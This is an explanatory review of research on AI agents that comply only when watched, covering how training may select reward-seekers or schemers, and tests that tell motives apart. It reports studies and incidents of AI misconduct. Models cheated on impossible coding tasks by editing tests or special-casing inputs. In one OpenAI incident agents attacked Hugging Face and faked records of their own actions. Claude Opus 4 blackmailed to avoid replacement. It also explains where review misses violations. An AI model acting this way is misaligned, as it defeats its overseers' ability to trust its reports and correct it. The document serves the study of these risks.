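Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, use the example of an agent that handles email and must never disclose the private content of messages. An unconditional complier never forwards any. A conditional complier forwards none while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. Baum and colleagues call an episode scored if the behaviour in it has consequences for the agent, by feeding back into training, an evaluation verdict or a decision to deploy. Their central claim, which they call the Observation, concerns any training objective *L* that depends only on behaviour in scored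 episodes. If two policies π and π′ produce the same distribution of behaviour over those episodes, then

L(π) = L(π′)

The proof follows directly from the definitions. *L* depends only on what happens in scored episodes, and by assumption the same things happen there, with the same probabilities, under both policies. A conditional complier that behaves perfectly in every scored episode therefore gets exactly the same value of *L* as the unconditional one. The two policies differ only in unscored episodes.

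The result is almost trivial, but it is easy to forget when an agent has passed thousands of tests. It doesn't assume that the agent is deceptive or has plans of its own. It would apply even to a policy that had merely learned to associate privacy with the presence of a reviewer.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), a revised version, separates scoring an episode from detecting a violation in it, which the original had treated as one. A reviewer can score an episode and still miss a violation, so the revision distinguishes three cases, shown here for a negotiation that the agent can save only by disclosing private information.

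| Episode | Unconditional complier | Conditional complier | What training registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, and a violation would be noticed | forwards nothing | forwards nothing | no difference |
| Scored, but a violation would be missed | forwards nothing; the deal stays stalled | forwards a message and closes the deal | more reward for the conditional complier |
| Not scored | forwards nothing | forwards a message when it pays | nothing |

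The first part of the revised Observation is that a conditional complier that correctly judges when a violation would be noticed is never penalized for a violation, and neither is the unconditional complier. The two can still differ in task reward, as the middle row shows. The second part is that if the conditional complier also complies in all the scored episodes, including those in which a violation would be missed, the objective does not distinguish the two.

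### The same loss, but not the same update

The original Observation also claimed that for two such policies "every update computed from such data coincides". This does not follow from their having the same loss, the quantity that training reduces. An update depends on a network's parameters as well as on the data, and two networks with different parameters can behave identically in scored episodes.

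A very small network is enough to show this. Suppose the email agent computes a score

z = ab + cdr − 4

and withholds private content with probability 1/(1 + e^−z). The number *r* is 1 if the agent sees signs of a review and 0 if it does not. Training can change *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

In one network, *a* and *b* are 3 and *c* and *d* are 0. Its score is 5 with or without a review, so it withholds private content 99.3% of the time. In the other, *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* and *d* are 3. With a review, its score is also 5, and it withholds 99.3% of the time. Without one, its score is −4, and it withholds 1.8% of the time. If all the scored episodes contain signs of a review, the two networks have exactly the same loss.

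Suppose each network withholds a message in a reviewed episode and earns more reward than expected. The policy-gradient rule moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score. The effect of *a* is proportional to *b*, and the effect of *c* is proportional to *d*. So the update increases *a* and *b* in the first network and leaves *c* and *d* at zero, while in the second it increases *c* and *d* and leaves *a* and *b* at zero. The same episode and reward therefore produce different updates, each strengthening the parameters that network was already using.

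The networks may stop behaving alike even in scored episodes. If *c* were 9 and *d* were 1, their product would still be 9, so the second network would behave as before. But a small update would raise its score about four and a half times as fast as when both were 3, since 9² + 1² = 82 and 3² + 3² = 18. Training can therefore affect two policies differently even when their records are identical.

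In the first network, *a* and *b* govern behaviour both with and without a review, so every reviewed episode also changes what the agent does when no review takes place, which is how any network generalises. This contradicts another claim in the original paper, that the parameters governing behaviour outside the scored episodes receive no training signal. However, the scored data cannot show whether the change in unreviewed behaviour went in the right direction.

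*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* no longer contains the claim about updates. It says behaviour in unscored episodes depends on inductive bias, the tendency of the network's design, the training algorithm and earlier training to favour one policy over another when both fit the data. The toy network fits that description well, because the difference between the two updates comes entirely from the starting parameters. The conclusion about evidence still holds, since someone who sees only the scored behaviour cannot tell which of the two networks produced it.

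### Why Baum and colleagues think more data will not help

The usual remedy for an ambiguous record is to collect more data. Machine-learning researchers often deal with distribution shift, where a system meets conditions that differ from those in its training data, by collecting data from the new conditions. This would work for the label agent in the game, since the designers could put the green label on defection for a few rounds and see what the agent does.

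Baum and colleagues argue that unnoticed violations are different because nobody can collect a record of them, since any violation an experimenter records has been noticed. Designers can secretly review an episode that looks unobserved, and if the agent misbehaves there, this shows that its compliance is conditional. But if it behaves well, it may have recognised the test. If the designers then train on the hidden tests, those tests become scored episodes, and an agent that complies conditionally could come to rely on whatever differences remain between the tests and real use. Some situations remain unscored however many times the designers repeat this process.

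Baum and colleagues compare this gap in the training record to what statisticians call data missing not at random. In a survey about tax evasion, the people who evade tax may be the ones who skip the question, and a larger survey would have the same gap. Similarly, a conditional complier breaks the rule only in the episodes where nobody would record it. Baum and colleagues also expect these violations to look different from ordinary failures. An agent in unfamiliar conditions tends to make errors in no particular direction, and these errors shrink as systems improve. A conditional complier's violations would serve its task, and should match the gaps in oversight more closely as the agent gets better at spotting them.

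The argument is strongest where the agent can tell scored episodes from unscored ones. A policy can respond only to its inputs and memory, which may not reveal whether an episode is scored. Suppose the designers let the email agent work normally and, after each episode ends, choose at random whether to audit it. Nothing the agent saw could have depended on that choice, so it must behave the same way, on average, in audited and unaudited episodes. If it disclosed private content in 1% of all episodes, the chance of finding no disclosures in 300 audits would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be evidence that disclosures are also rare in the unaudited episodes.

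Still, auditors would miss violations they can't recognise. The agent might also comply because of the random audits. Baum and colleagues point out that random audits make it harder for an agent to predict when a violation would be noticed, but a large enough gain could still outweigh the expected penalty. So clean audits can be evidence of how often the agent discloses things while the audits continue, but they don't show what it would do if they stopped.

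### Whether a hidden difference matters

One might object that there is no point in distinguishing motives that never lead to different behaviour. If the payment always appears, the labels never move and someone reviews every email, the agents being compared will always behave identically. Dennett holds that having a belief is a matter of being reliably predictable in a certain way, and on that view it is not obvious what is left to disagree about.

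The reply is that a motive concerns what an agent would do, as well as what it does. A glass that never leaves the cupboard is still fragile. If the payment stopped tomorrow, the joint-payoff agent would cooperate and the payment agent would defect. This is already true because of how the agents work now. In the email example, the two networks have different weights before either has handled an unreviewed message.

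The objection does succeed against differences that no possible change would reveal. For example, an agent that maximises *R* and one that minimises −*R* would behave identically under any change, unless someone separated the planner from the reward.

A practical version of the objection is that the difference is real but unlikely ever to come up. Baum and colleagues say in *Norms at a Price* that the Observation becomes a safety problem only if the agent also operates in some episodes that nobody scores and can tell, better than chance, which these are. Both conditions seem likely to hold for agents that work on their own. People use such agents largely to avoid checking every action, and an agent that chooses its own tools and channels may be able to affect whether anyone sees what it does.

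### An experiment that recovered motives from conduct

Behaviour may still reveal something about a motive. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tested how much it reveals when the right answer is known. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play a text adventure on a grid of 100 rooms. A prompt assigned it one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. The wealth prompt, for example, included the words "If it has value, you must have it." The prompt also assigned one of nine belief systems from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which combine a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic), for a total of 36 profiles.

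Starace and Soule then trained some networks to identify the motivation from the record of a game and others to identify the belief system. They used 10,338 games and kept 1,559 of them for the final test. The networks identified the motivation with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The best network for belief systems was right 34.0% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

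Some of the difference arises because a desire for wealth shows more directly in behaviour than a belief system does. An agent that wants wealth picks up valuable things, but an agent that helps a stranger could be following a duty, acting from compassion, obeying a rule or keeping the world in balance. The *Dungeons & Dragons* scheme puts these reasons in four separate categories. Accuracy ranged from 23.2% for lawful neutral agents to 59.4% for chaotic evil ones. Distinguishing cooperation for the partner's sake from cooperation for a payment seems more like identifying a belief system, since both involve different reasons for the same helpful act.

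The success with motivations owes a lot to the game's design. Starace and Soule wrote the items so that the four motivations would lead to different choices. A heavy golden idol, for instance, appeals to an agent that wants wealth but slows down one that wants speed. In the cooperation game, the equivalent would be rounds in which the payment favours one option and the joint payoff favours the other. The training rounds contain no such conflict. A classifier identifying the joint-payoff, payment and label agents from those rounds would be right one time in three, however many rounds it had.

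They also kept only the games in which the agent earned at least 70% of the points available for acting in character. This was a sensible way to check that the prompts had worked, but it removed many of the games in which the agent's conduct didn't match its motive. The networks' input also included questions that the agents asked during play, such as whether a sceptre was valuable. The questions probably weren't essential, since an earlier type of network identified motivations with 99.9% accuracy without them.

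A harder test applied the same networks, without retraining, to games played by other language models. Accuracy on motivations fell to between 59% and 64%. The networks still recognised almost every agent motivated by wealth, but only 6% to 21% of those motivated by safety. A separate check suggested that the new models played their roles about as coherently as the original one. The networks had learned how one model plays an agent motivated by safety, which did not reliably predict how other models play one.

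The short list of motives matters even more, because the motivation network could give only four answers. If an agent had wanted something else, such as to please whoever was reading the transcript, the network would still have classified it as seeking wealth, safety, exploration or speed. Starace and Soule acknowledge that their fixed set of categories may not capture the complexity of real belief systems, and the same limit applies to the four motivations. The network also had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, whereas designers who have just trained a new policy don't have a complete list of the motives it might have, or a labelled sample of each. A conditional complier would be especially hard to add to the list, because the labelled examples would have to include what it does when it expects nobody to notice.

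## Which motives training makes more likely

A training record may fit several motives, but some of them have a better chance than others of coming out of training in control.

### Selection through behaviour

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to compare those chances. It deals with cognitive patterns, which are pieces of processing inside a network that affect what the agent does. In the cooperation game, two such patterns are adding the payment to one's own payoff and choosing the green label. A pattern's actions can lead training to strengthen that pattern. The model predicts that the patterns in control after training will tend to be those whose actions did most to put them in control.

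For an agent that writes programs and has to pass automatic tests, the chain of causes looks roughly like this:

the agent writes a program → the program passes the tests → the grader gives a high score → training strengthens the patterns behind the program → the company deploys the model, and those patterns shape its work → the work has long-term effects

The full graph has branches because a pattern can also gain influence in other ways, such as by doing well in the evaluations the company uses to choose which model to deploy. A pattern is fit if its behaviour leads to influence in deployment, and it can be fit while aiming at any of several points on the chain. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends the model and describes three families of fit patterns.

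| Family | What it aims at | What it might do as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | influence in deployment, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward | work out what the grader will score highly and write that |
| Schemer | something it could achieve later by having influence | pass the tests so that the company deploys it with its long-term goal intact |
| Patchwork of narrower motives | several things that usually come before reward | make tests pass, copy expected answers into the program, agree with the user |

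Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker. The payment agent in the game follows the displayed payment, so it is closer to a patchwork with a single motive than to a reward-seeker. The families matter because agents from different families should behave differently in new situations. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, whereas a habit of copying expected answers would help little where there are none to copy.

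An agent with the intended reason also aims at something that comes before reward. If it wants the user to have a working program, it is as fit as the others as long as the highest-scoring program is the one the user wanted. But if some of the tests are wrong, it loses points that a fitness-seeker collects. Redwood Research mentions a technique, inoculation prompting, that can narrow this gap. The training prompt includes an instruction to exploit faulty tests, so an agent that simply follows instructions earns those points too.

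### What decides among equally fit motives

If several motives produce the behaviour that training favours most, which one emerges depends on other properties, which Redwood Research calls "implicit priors". One such property is breadth. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single aim that applies to every task, so every task can strengthen it, whereas a narrow habit is reinforced only where it helps.

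Suppose an agent reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts at a task. It succeeds in 80% of those attempts and in 50% of the others, and each success earns a reward of 1. One parameter, shared across all tasks, sets how often the agent reasons about the grader, and each task has a separate parameter for ordinary skill. Under the probability formula from the game, the average policy-gradient update from one task to the shared parameter is proportional to 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.8 − 0.5), or about 0.003. The update to the skill parameter is proportional to 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.25. With one task, the skill parameter therefore moves about 80 times as fast, and the agent's success rate without reasoning about the grader will probably pass 80% before it reasons about the grader at all often.

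With 1,000 tasks, the updates to the shared parameter add up to about 3, while each skill parameter still gets 0.25, so reasoning about the grader now spreads first. Turner raised this possibility when he said that many different tasks might all reinforce the aim of getting reward. This result assumes that ordinary skill does not carry over from one task to another. Much of it does, as with arithmetic, and skill that carries over gets the same advantage.

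Breadth favours schemers as much as other fitness-seeking agents, but schemers need an extra piece of reasoning. A schemer has to keep in mind that it is doing well in training only to serve its long-term goal, and that it should stop if this no longer helps. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer may never use this reasoning during training, and so could lose it and end up seeking influence without remembering why.

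Unused processing may disappear during training, but the policy-gradient rule does not guarantee it. In the two-network example, an update left the unused parameters unchanged. Something else has to remove the unused processing, such as a penalty on large parameters or later learning that overwrites it.

### Varieties of fitness-seeker

An agent could aim at any of several things closely tied to whether training selects it, and reward is only one of them. A reward-seeker in the usual sense wants a high reward for the current episode. Another agent might want a high return for the single action it is taking, because the return sets the size of the policy-gradient update. If an episode has one reward at the end and no discounting, every action has the same return, and the two agents behave alike. A third agent might want influence in deployment, even if that means getting less reward. Redwood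 Research calls this agent a deployment influence-seeker and considers it about as plausible as a reward-seeker.

What Redwood Research calls an honest test would distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers. The developers give the model real control over its own training inside an isolated system, and truthfully tell it so. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers would then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker would leave the reward alone because it wants to be deployed. Developers who kept retraining until no model failed the test might therefore remove the reward-seekers and keep the influence-seekers. Passing would not show that a model was an influence-seeker, since a schemer or an agent that acts for the intended reason would also leave the reward alone.

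These are idealised cases, and Redwood Research expects real agents to have mixed and less clear-cut motives. It also expects that agents may change their aims when they reflect on them, perhaps because an agent is more likely to preserve a goal about the distant future than a wish for reward now. A model of how training selects motives by the behaviour they produce is of little use for predicting how those motives change afterwards.

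### When an unnoticed violation pays

As the email example showed, a conditional complier can earn more than an unconditional one in scored episodes where the reviewer would miss a violation. Baum and colleagues argue that training therefore favours the conditional complier. They argue that the strength of this effect depends on goal pressure, their term for how much training rewards finishing the task compared with stopping or handing the decision back to a person. Developers have a reason to set goal pressure high, since agents otherwise give up on tasks they could have finished legitimately.

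Suppose an agent is scored on 100 episodes, earning 1 for finishing the task and 0 for stopping. In 10 of them, it can finish only by committing a violation that nobody will notice. An agent that always complies stops in those 10 and earns 90, while an agent that complies only when a violation would be noticed finishes every episode and earns 100.

Now let the reviewer notice a violation with probability *q*. If that happens, the agent gets nothing for the task and pays a penalty *c*. On average a violation earns

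(1 − q) − qc = 1 − q(1 + c)

so violating beats stopping only if *q* is below 1/(1 + c). For a penalty of 4, the limit is 0.2. An agent that violates the rule in all 10 hard episodes earns 95 in total if *q* is 0.1, and 85 if *q* is 0.3.

An agent that can tell the episodes apart does better. Suppose the reviewer never notices violations in five of the hard episodes and notices them 60% of the time in the other five. The average chance of being caught is 30%, so an agent that violates the rule in all ten still earns only 85. An agent that violates it only in the five where the reviewer never notices earns 95. So even when review is strict on average, an agent that has learned where it is weak can still have an advantage.

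Designers can also reward the agent for stopping. If an honest report that the task is impossible earns *s*, violating has a higher expected reward than reporting only when *q* is below (1 − *s*)/(1 + *c*). With a penalty *c* of 4, raising *s* from 0 to 0.5 lowers this limit from 0.2 to 0.1. If stopping earns as much as finishing, violating never has the higher expected reward, but the agent also gains nothing by working on a hard task it could finish.

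Baum and colleagues expect the effect to build up over rounds of training, because each round removes the violations that reviewers noticed while unnoticed ones keep earning reward. They claim to know the effect's direction but not its size, which depends on the goal pressure and on how often a task can be finished only by breaking a rule without anyone noticing. The argument also does not establish the motive, since a reward-seeker and a schemer could both be conditional compliers.

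An incident from July 2026 illustrates the argument. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. An estimated 30–40% of the test's targets could not be hacked in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as "highly persistent". Some faked records of their own actions because they believed the scorer would check them, although apparently nobody had built such a check. The incident fits the account well, but a single case involving an unusually persistent model cannot show how common such behaviour is.

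### Tasks with no legitimate solution

Experiments can create the same situation on purpose. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing collections and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In one version they changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the other they kept the original test and added a copy with a different answer, so that no ordinary program could pass both. The instructions gave the specification priority over the tests and forbade changing the tests. Any agent that passed had broken these instructions, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

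GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the realistic multi-file tasks with one altered answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9% of the short self-contained problems with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote programs that recognised the test input, or that counted how many times the test had called them and changed their answer the second time.

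Giving the agents a way to end the task made a large difference to how often some of them cheated. The prompt for the multi-file tasks told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but the set-up kept returning failed submissions to them for another try. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a phrase to end the task and call for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. These results fit the idea that agents violate instructions more when they have no acceptable way to stop.

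Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their results do not show that training caused the violations by rewarding them. Testing the selection argument would require training the same starting model under high and low goal pressure and comparing the results. The wording of the task explains part of the behaviour. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests, which is impossible. An agent that wanted to help might reasonably have guessed that the tests mattered more.

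Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same idea with newer models and added a condition relevant to conditional compliance. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with four tests that matched the specification and one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. In half of the episodes, they included a note that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

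| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage for a single model comes from 60 episodes. Ozer and Nti preregistered a test on five of these models, which found no statistically significant effect of the note. They added Kimi and Gemini later and treat the model-by-model comparisons as exploratory. If the figures hold up, two of the seven models cheated less when they expected an audit, as conditional compliers would. Three cheated about equally often either way, so fear of an auditor did not govern their choice.

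Kimi's behaviour is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. In 70 of the 83 episodes where it cheated, Kimi clearly explained the conflict in its report and asked the team to correct the test. An agent that only wanted to avoid notice would not have volunteered this. The note may have made Kimi take the specification more seriously, or Kimi may have considered violations acceptable if it disclosed them.

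In a final condition, Ozer and Nti told all seven models that the specification took priority over a test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None cheated in 280 episodes. This is hard to reconcile with a strong motive to pass tests by any means. But the instruction both made clear what the designers wanted and gave the agents an acceptable way to stop, so the result does not show which of the two prevented cheating.

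### Simplicity, pretraining and early habits

Even where a violation would earn more reward, other factors may keep an agent compliant. An agent that always complies never has to work out whether anyone is watching, so a training process that favours simple policies should favour it. Baum and colleagues accept this, but point out that training may also favour reusing abilities a model already has, and that language models can often tell a test from real use before any reinforcement learning for compliance begins. For such a model, checking whether anyone is watching adds little complexity.

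They also argue that such preferences matter only between policies that fit the data about equally well, and that the unconditional complier fits worse under goal pressure. How much worse depends on how often episodes reward an unnoticed violation. In the example above, the complier lost 10 points in 100, which a mild preference for simplicity would probably not outweigh. If only one episode in 10,000 rewarded such a violation, the loss would be a hundredth of a percent, and the same preference could easily outweigh it.

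Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to continue text, may supply motives as well as abilities. The text contains many characters with motives, and reinforcement learning can strengthen one of these instead of creating a new one. Baum and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Lynch and others placed sixteen models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 96% of runs. Its developer, Anthropic, later attributed the motive mainly to text that portrays AI as wanting to preserve itself. Later models reportedly had a blackmail rate of zero after training on documents about their intended values and on fiction about ethical AI. Baum and colleagues reply that these results come from tests in which a violation would be noticed, so they are weak evidence about unwatched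 behaviour.

The agent's starting point can matter a great deal, as the earlier calculation shows. If pretraining raised the share of attempts in which the agent reasons about the grader from 1% to 20%, the first update to the shared parameter would be about 16 times as large. A well-meaning character would get the same advantage if pretraining had made it common.

Early habits can also prevent training from reinforcing a violation that would earn more reward, because the policy-gradient rule strengthens only actions the agent takes. Suppose an agent has already learned to keep messages private and discloses one on only 1 in 10,000 occasions. If training includes 1,000 occasions when disclosure would earn more reward, the chance that the agent discloses a message on at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. In the other 90% of training runs, the conditional complier's extra reward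 has no effect, because the agent never receives it. Redwood Research acknowledges such barriers in a footnote. Some agents trained in mazes have likewise kept goals they acquired early. Longer training or more exploration would make the barrier easier to overcome.

### Counting the possible motives

A different kind of argument relies on counting the possible motives of each kind. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, observes that almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme. Whether it valued paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, doing well in training would help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. Models that do well without scheming need more specific goals, so in this sense there are more possible schemers. According to what he calls the strict counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer. That follows only if training is equally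 likely to select each individual model that does well. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser argument that, because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, the possibility deserves serious attention unless someone gives a reason why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Each remaining problem could have any of 19,999 answers, so almost every function that fits the examples is wrong on nearly all of them, yet the network learned to add. By rewarding bad performance on held-out data, researchers have deliberately produced networks that fail to generalise, but ordinary training avoids them.

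They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The answer then depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing them into "the model schemes" and "it does not" gives a 50% probability of scheming, while dividing them by goal gives a probability close to 100%. This seems to refute the strict argument.

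This objection is weaker against the looser counting argument. The addition example shows that training makes some functions more likely than others, but not whether it makes honest motives more likely than scheming ones. A schemer does not fail to generalise as a bad adder does, because it pursues the same goal competently during and after training. Belrose and Pope offer some direct reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But adding one note cut Kimi's cheating rate by more than half, so this tendency does not prevent large changes in response to small cues. Baum and colleagues avoid the dispute because their argument compares the rewards of two policies and does not count goals.

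Belrose and Pope also question whether there are goals to count. In their view, a network learns many habits, each triggered by particular situations, and a goal is a way of describing the resulting behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, snapping at dots feeds the frog just as well as snapping at flies, so Fodor concluded that natural selection could not have made the frog aim at one rather than the other. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce a frog that does the right thing in the situations it is likely to meet.

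Designers, though, are likely to face some situations in which a dot is not a fly. An experimenter could test the frog's response to such a dot by flicking a black pellet past it.

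## What changing the environment shows

Two tests are enough to tell the three cooperating agents apart. In the withdrawal test, the display shows a payment of zero. In the swap test, the payment stays at 3, but the partner now gets from cooperation what it used to get from defection, and vice versa. The option called "cooperate" keeps its name, green label and payoff to the agent.

| | Withdrawal test | Swap test |
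|---|---|---|
| **Joint-payoff agent, partner cooperates** | cooperate 3 + 3 = 6; defect 5 + 0 = 5 | cooperate 3 + 0 = 3; defect 5 + 3 = 8 |
| **Joint-payoff agent, partner defects** | cooperate 0 + 5 = 5; defect 1 + 1 = 2 | cooperate 0 + 1 = 1; defect 1 + 5 = 6 |
| **Payment agent, partner cooperates** | cooperate 3 + 0 = 3; defect 5 + 0 = 5 | cooperate 3 + 3 = 6; defect 5 + 0 = 5 |
| **Payment agent, partner defects** | cooperate 0 + 0 = 0; defect 1 + 0 = 1 | cooperate 0 + 3 = 3; defect 1 + 0 = 1 |
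| **Label agent** | cooperates | cooperates |

Only the payment agent defects in the withdrawal test, and only the joint-payoff agent defects in the swap test, where defecting helps the partner. The label agent cooperates in both.

These results identify the agent only because the experimenter already knows that it is one of the three. An agent that counted only its partner's payoff would act like the joint-payoff agent in both tests, and one that cooperated whatever the display showed would act like the label agent. Two tests with two possible results each can sort agents into at most four groups. The mixed agent described earlier, which adds half its partner's payoff and half the payment to its own payoff, falls into the fourth group when its partner cooperates. It defects in both tests, because cooperating scores 4.5 in each, while defecting scores 5 in the withdrawal test and 6.5 in the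 swap test.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

The withdrawal test makes an outcome impossible whatever the agent does. Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on the opposite change, which makes the outcome certain whatever the agent does. Under their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

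In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. By the same reasoning as with the watered plants, he intended to get the money. But the loss of the car was a foreseen side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

For an agent with policy π and utility *U*, the main condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

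Here π̂ is some other policy the agent could have followed, and *Y* is a set of outcomes. *Y* must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would satisfy the condition. This requirement keeps side effects out of *Y*.

Suppose the partner in the game cooperates. The joint-payoff agent scores cooperation at 6. If the partner were certain to get 3 whatever the agent did, defection would score 5 + 3 = 8 and the agent would defect, so it intended its partner's gain. Fixing the partner's payoff changes nothing for the payment agent, which still scores cooperation at 6 and defection at 5. But if the payment of 3 were guaranteed, defection would score 8 and this agent would defect too. It therefore intended to get the payment, and its partner's gain was a side effect.

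The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Suppose an agent receives a payment equal to its partner's payoff and cares only about its own payoff and that payment. If its partner were certain to get 3, the payment would also be certain, and the agent would defect. By the definition, it intended its partner's gain, but only as a way to get paid. To distinguish it from the joint-payoff agent, an experimenter has to guarantee the payment while the partner's payoff still depends on the agent's choice. The paid agent then defects, because defecting gives it 8 and cooperating gives it 6, while the joint-payoff agent keeps cooperating.

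These calculations use each agent's scoring rule, which nobody can find by inspecting a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the definition. An observer fixes the outcome in the agent's actual environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes would have produced the change, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome.

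The two versions provably agree if the agent adopts the best policy for its own utility under every possible intervention, and if it chooses its original policy over the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

The proof compares π and π̂ after the outcomes are fixed at the values they would have under π. Fixing them makes no difference to an agent that follows π, so π is worth as much as before. Suppose the agent did not intend the outcomes. Then π̂ is still worth less than π, so by the first assumption the agent does not switch to it. Now suppose the agent did intend them. Then π̂ becomes at least as good as π. If π̂ is better, the agent switches by the first assumption, and if the two are equal, it switches by the second.

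A tie between the two options shows why the second assumption is necessary. If the joint-payoff agent's own payoff were always 3, guaranteeing its partner 3 as well would make both options worth 6. If the agent then kept cooperating out of habit, it would wrongly appear not to have cared about its partner.

The first assumption is much stronger because it requires an agent that notices every change, understands its consequences and responds perfectly. If an experimenter fixed the partner's payoff without changing the display, the joint-payoff agent, unaware of the change, would keep cooperating, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the partner's gain had been a side effect.

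Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on OpenAI's GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit when the user asked about breakfast. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user's question mentioned a banana, but went on hinting when the question mentioned an apple instead. The apple control shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to the name of any fruit.

The test worked less well on a translation task. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. The added sentence guarantees that the user has this knowledge, and GPT-4's behaviour changed, so by the test GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make C-4.

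Ward and colleagues offer two readings. On the first, the test is wrong. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, so the sentence changed its beliefs as well as the outcome. They compare this to a man who, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. On the second reading, GPT-4 knew what it was translating, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to instruct the user.

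A further prompt in which the user writes "I don't know how to make C-4" could help to narrow this down, because it names the explosive without guaranteeing the outcome. If GPT-4 refused, that would suggest it was reacting to the name. The refusal still would not show which of the two readings is right, since the name could have changed either what GPT-4 believed or how it weighed harm.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal competently

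Researchers were changing the environments of trained agents before this definition existed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and everything else earned 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

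Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stayed competent in the new setting but pursued a goal other than the one the reward was for. If it had walked into the first enemy, we would have learned only that it lacked skill, and nothing about its motive.

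Ward and colleagues apply their definition to this agent. The agent still headed for the end of the level when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. But the coin may have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often than that. When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin far less often.

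The experiment with random coins was consistent with at least two motives. The agent might have been moving right, or it might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish between the two. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so it was moving right.

The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. A single training run had thus produced a critic that assigned high value to the wall and a policy that went right, although the reward was for neither.

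In a second game, the agent was a mouse in a maze and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. They also trained agents with the cheese at varying places in an area around the corner, and these agents still relied on location until the area was quite large. Researchers still use the design, for instance in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

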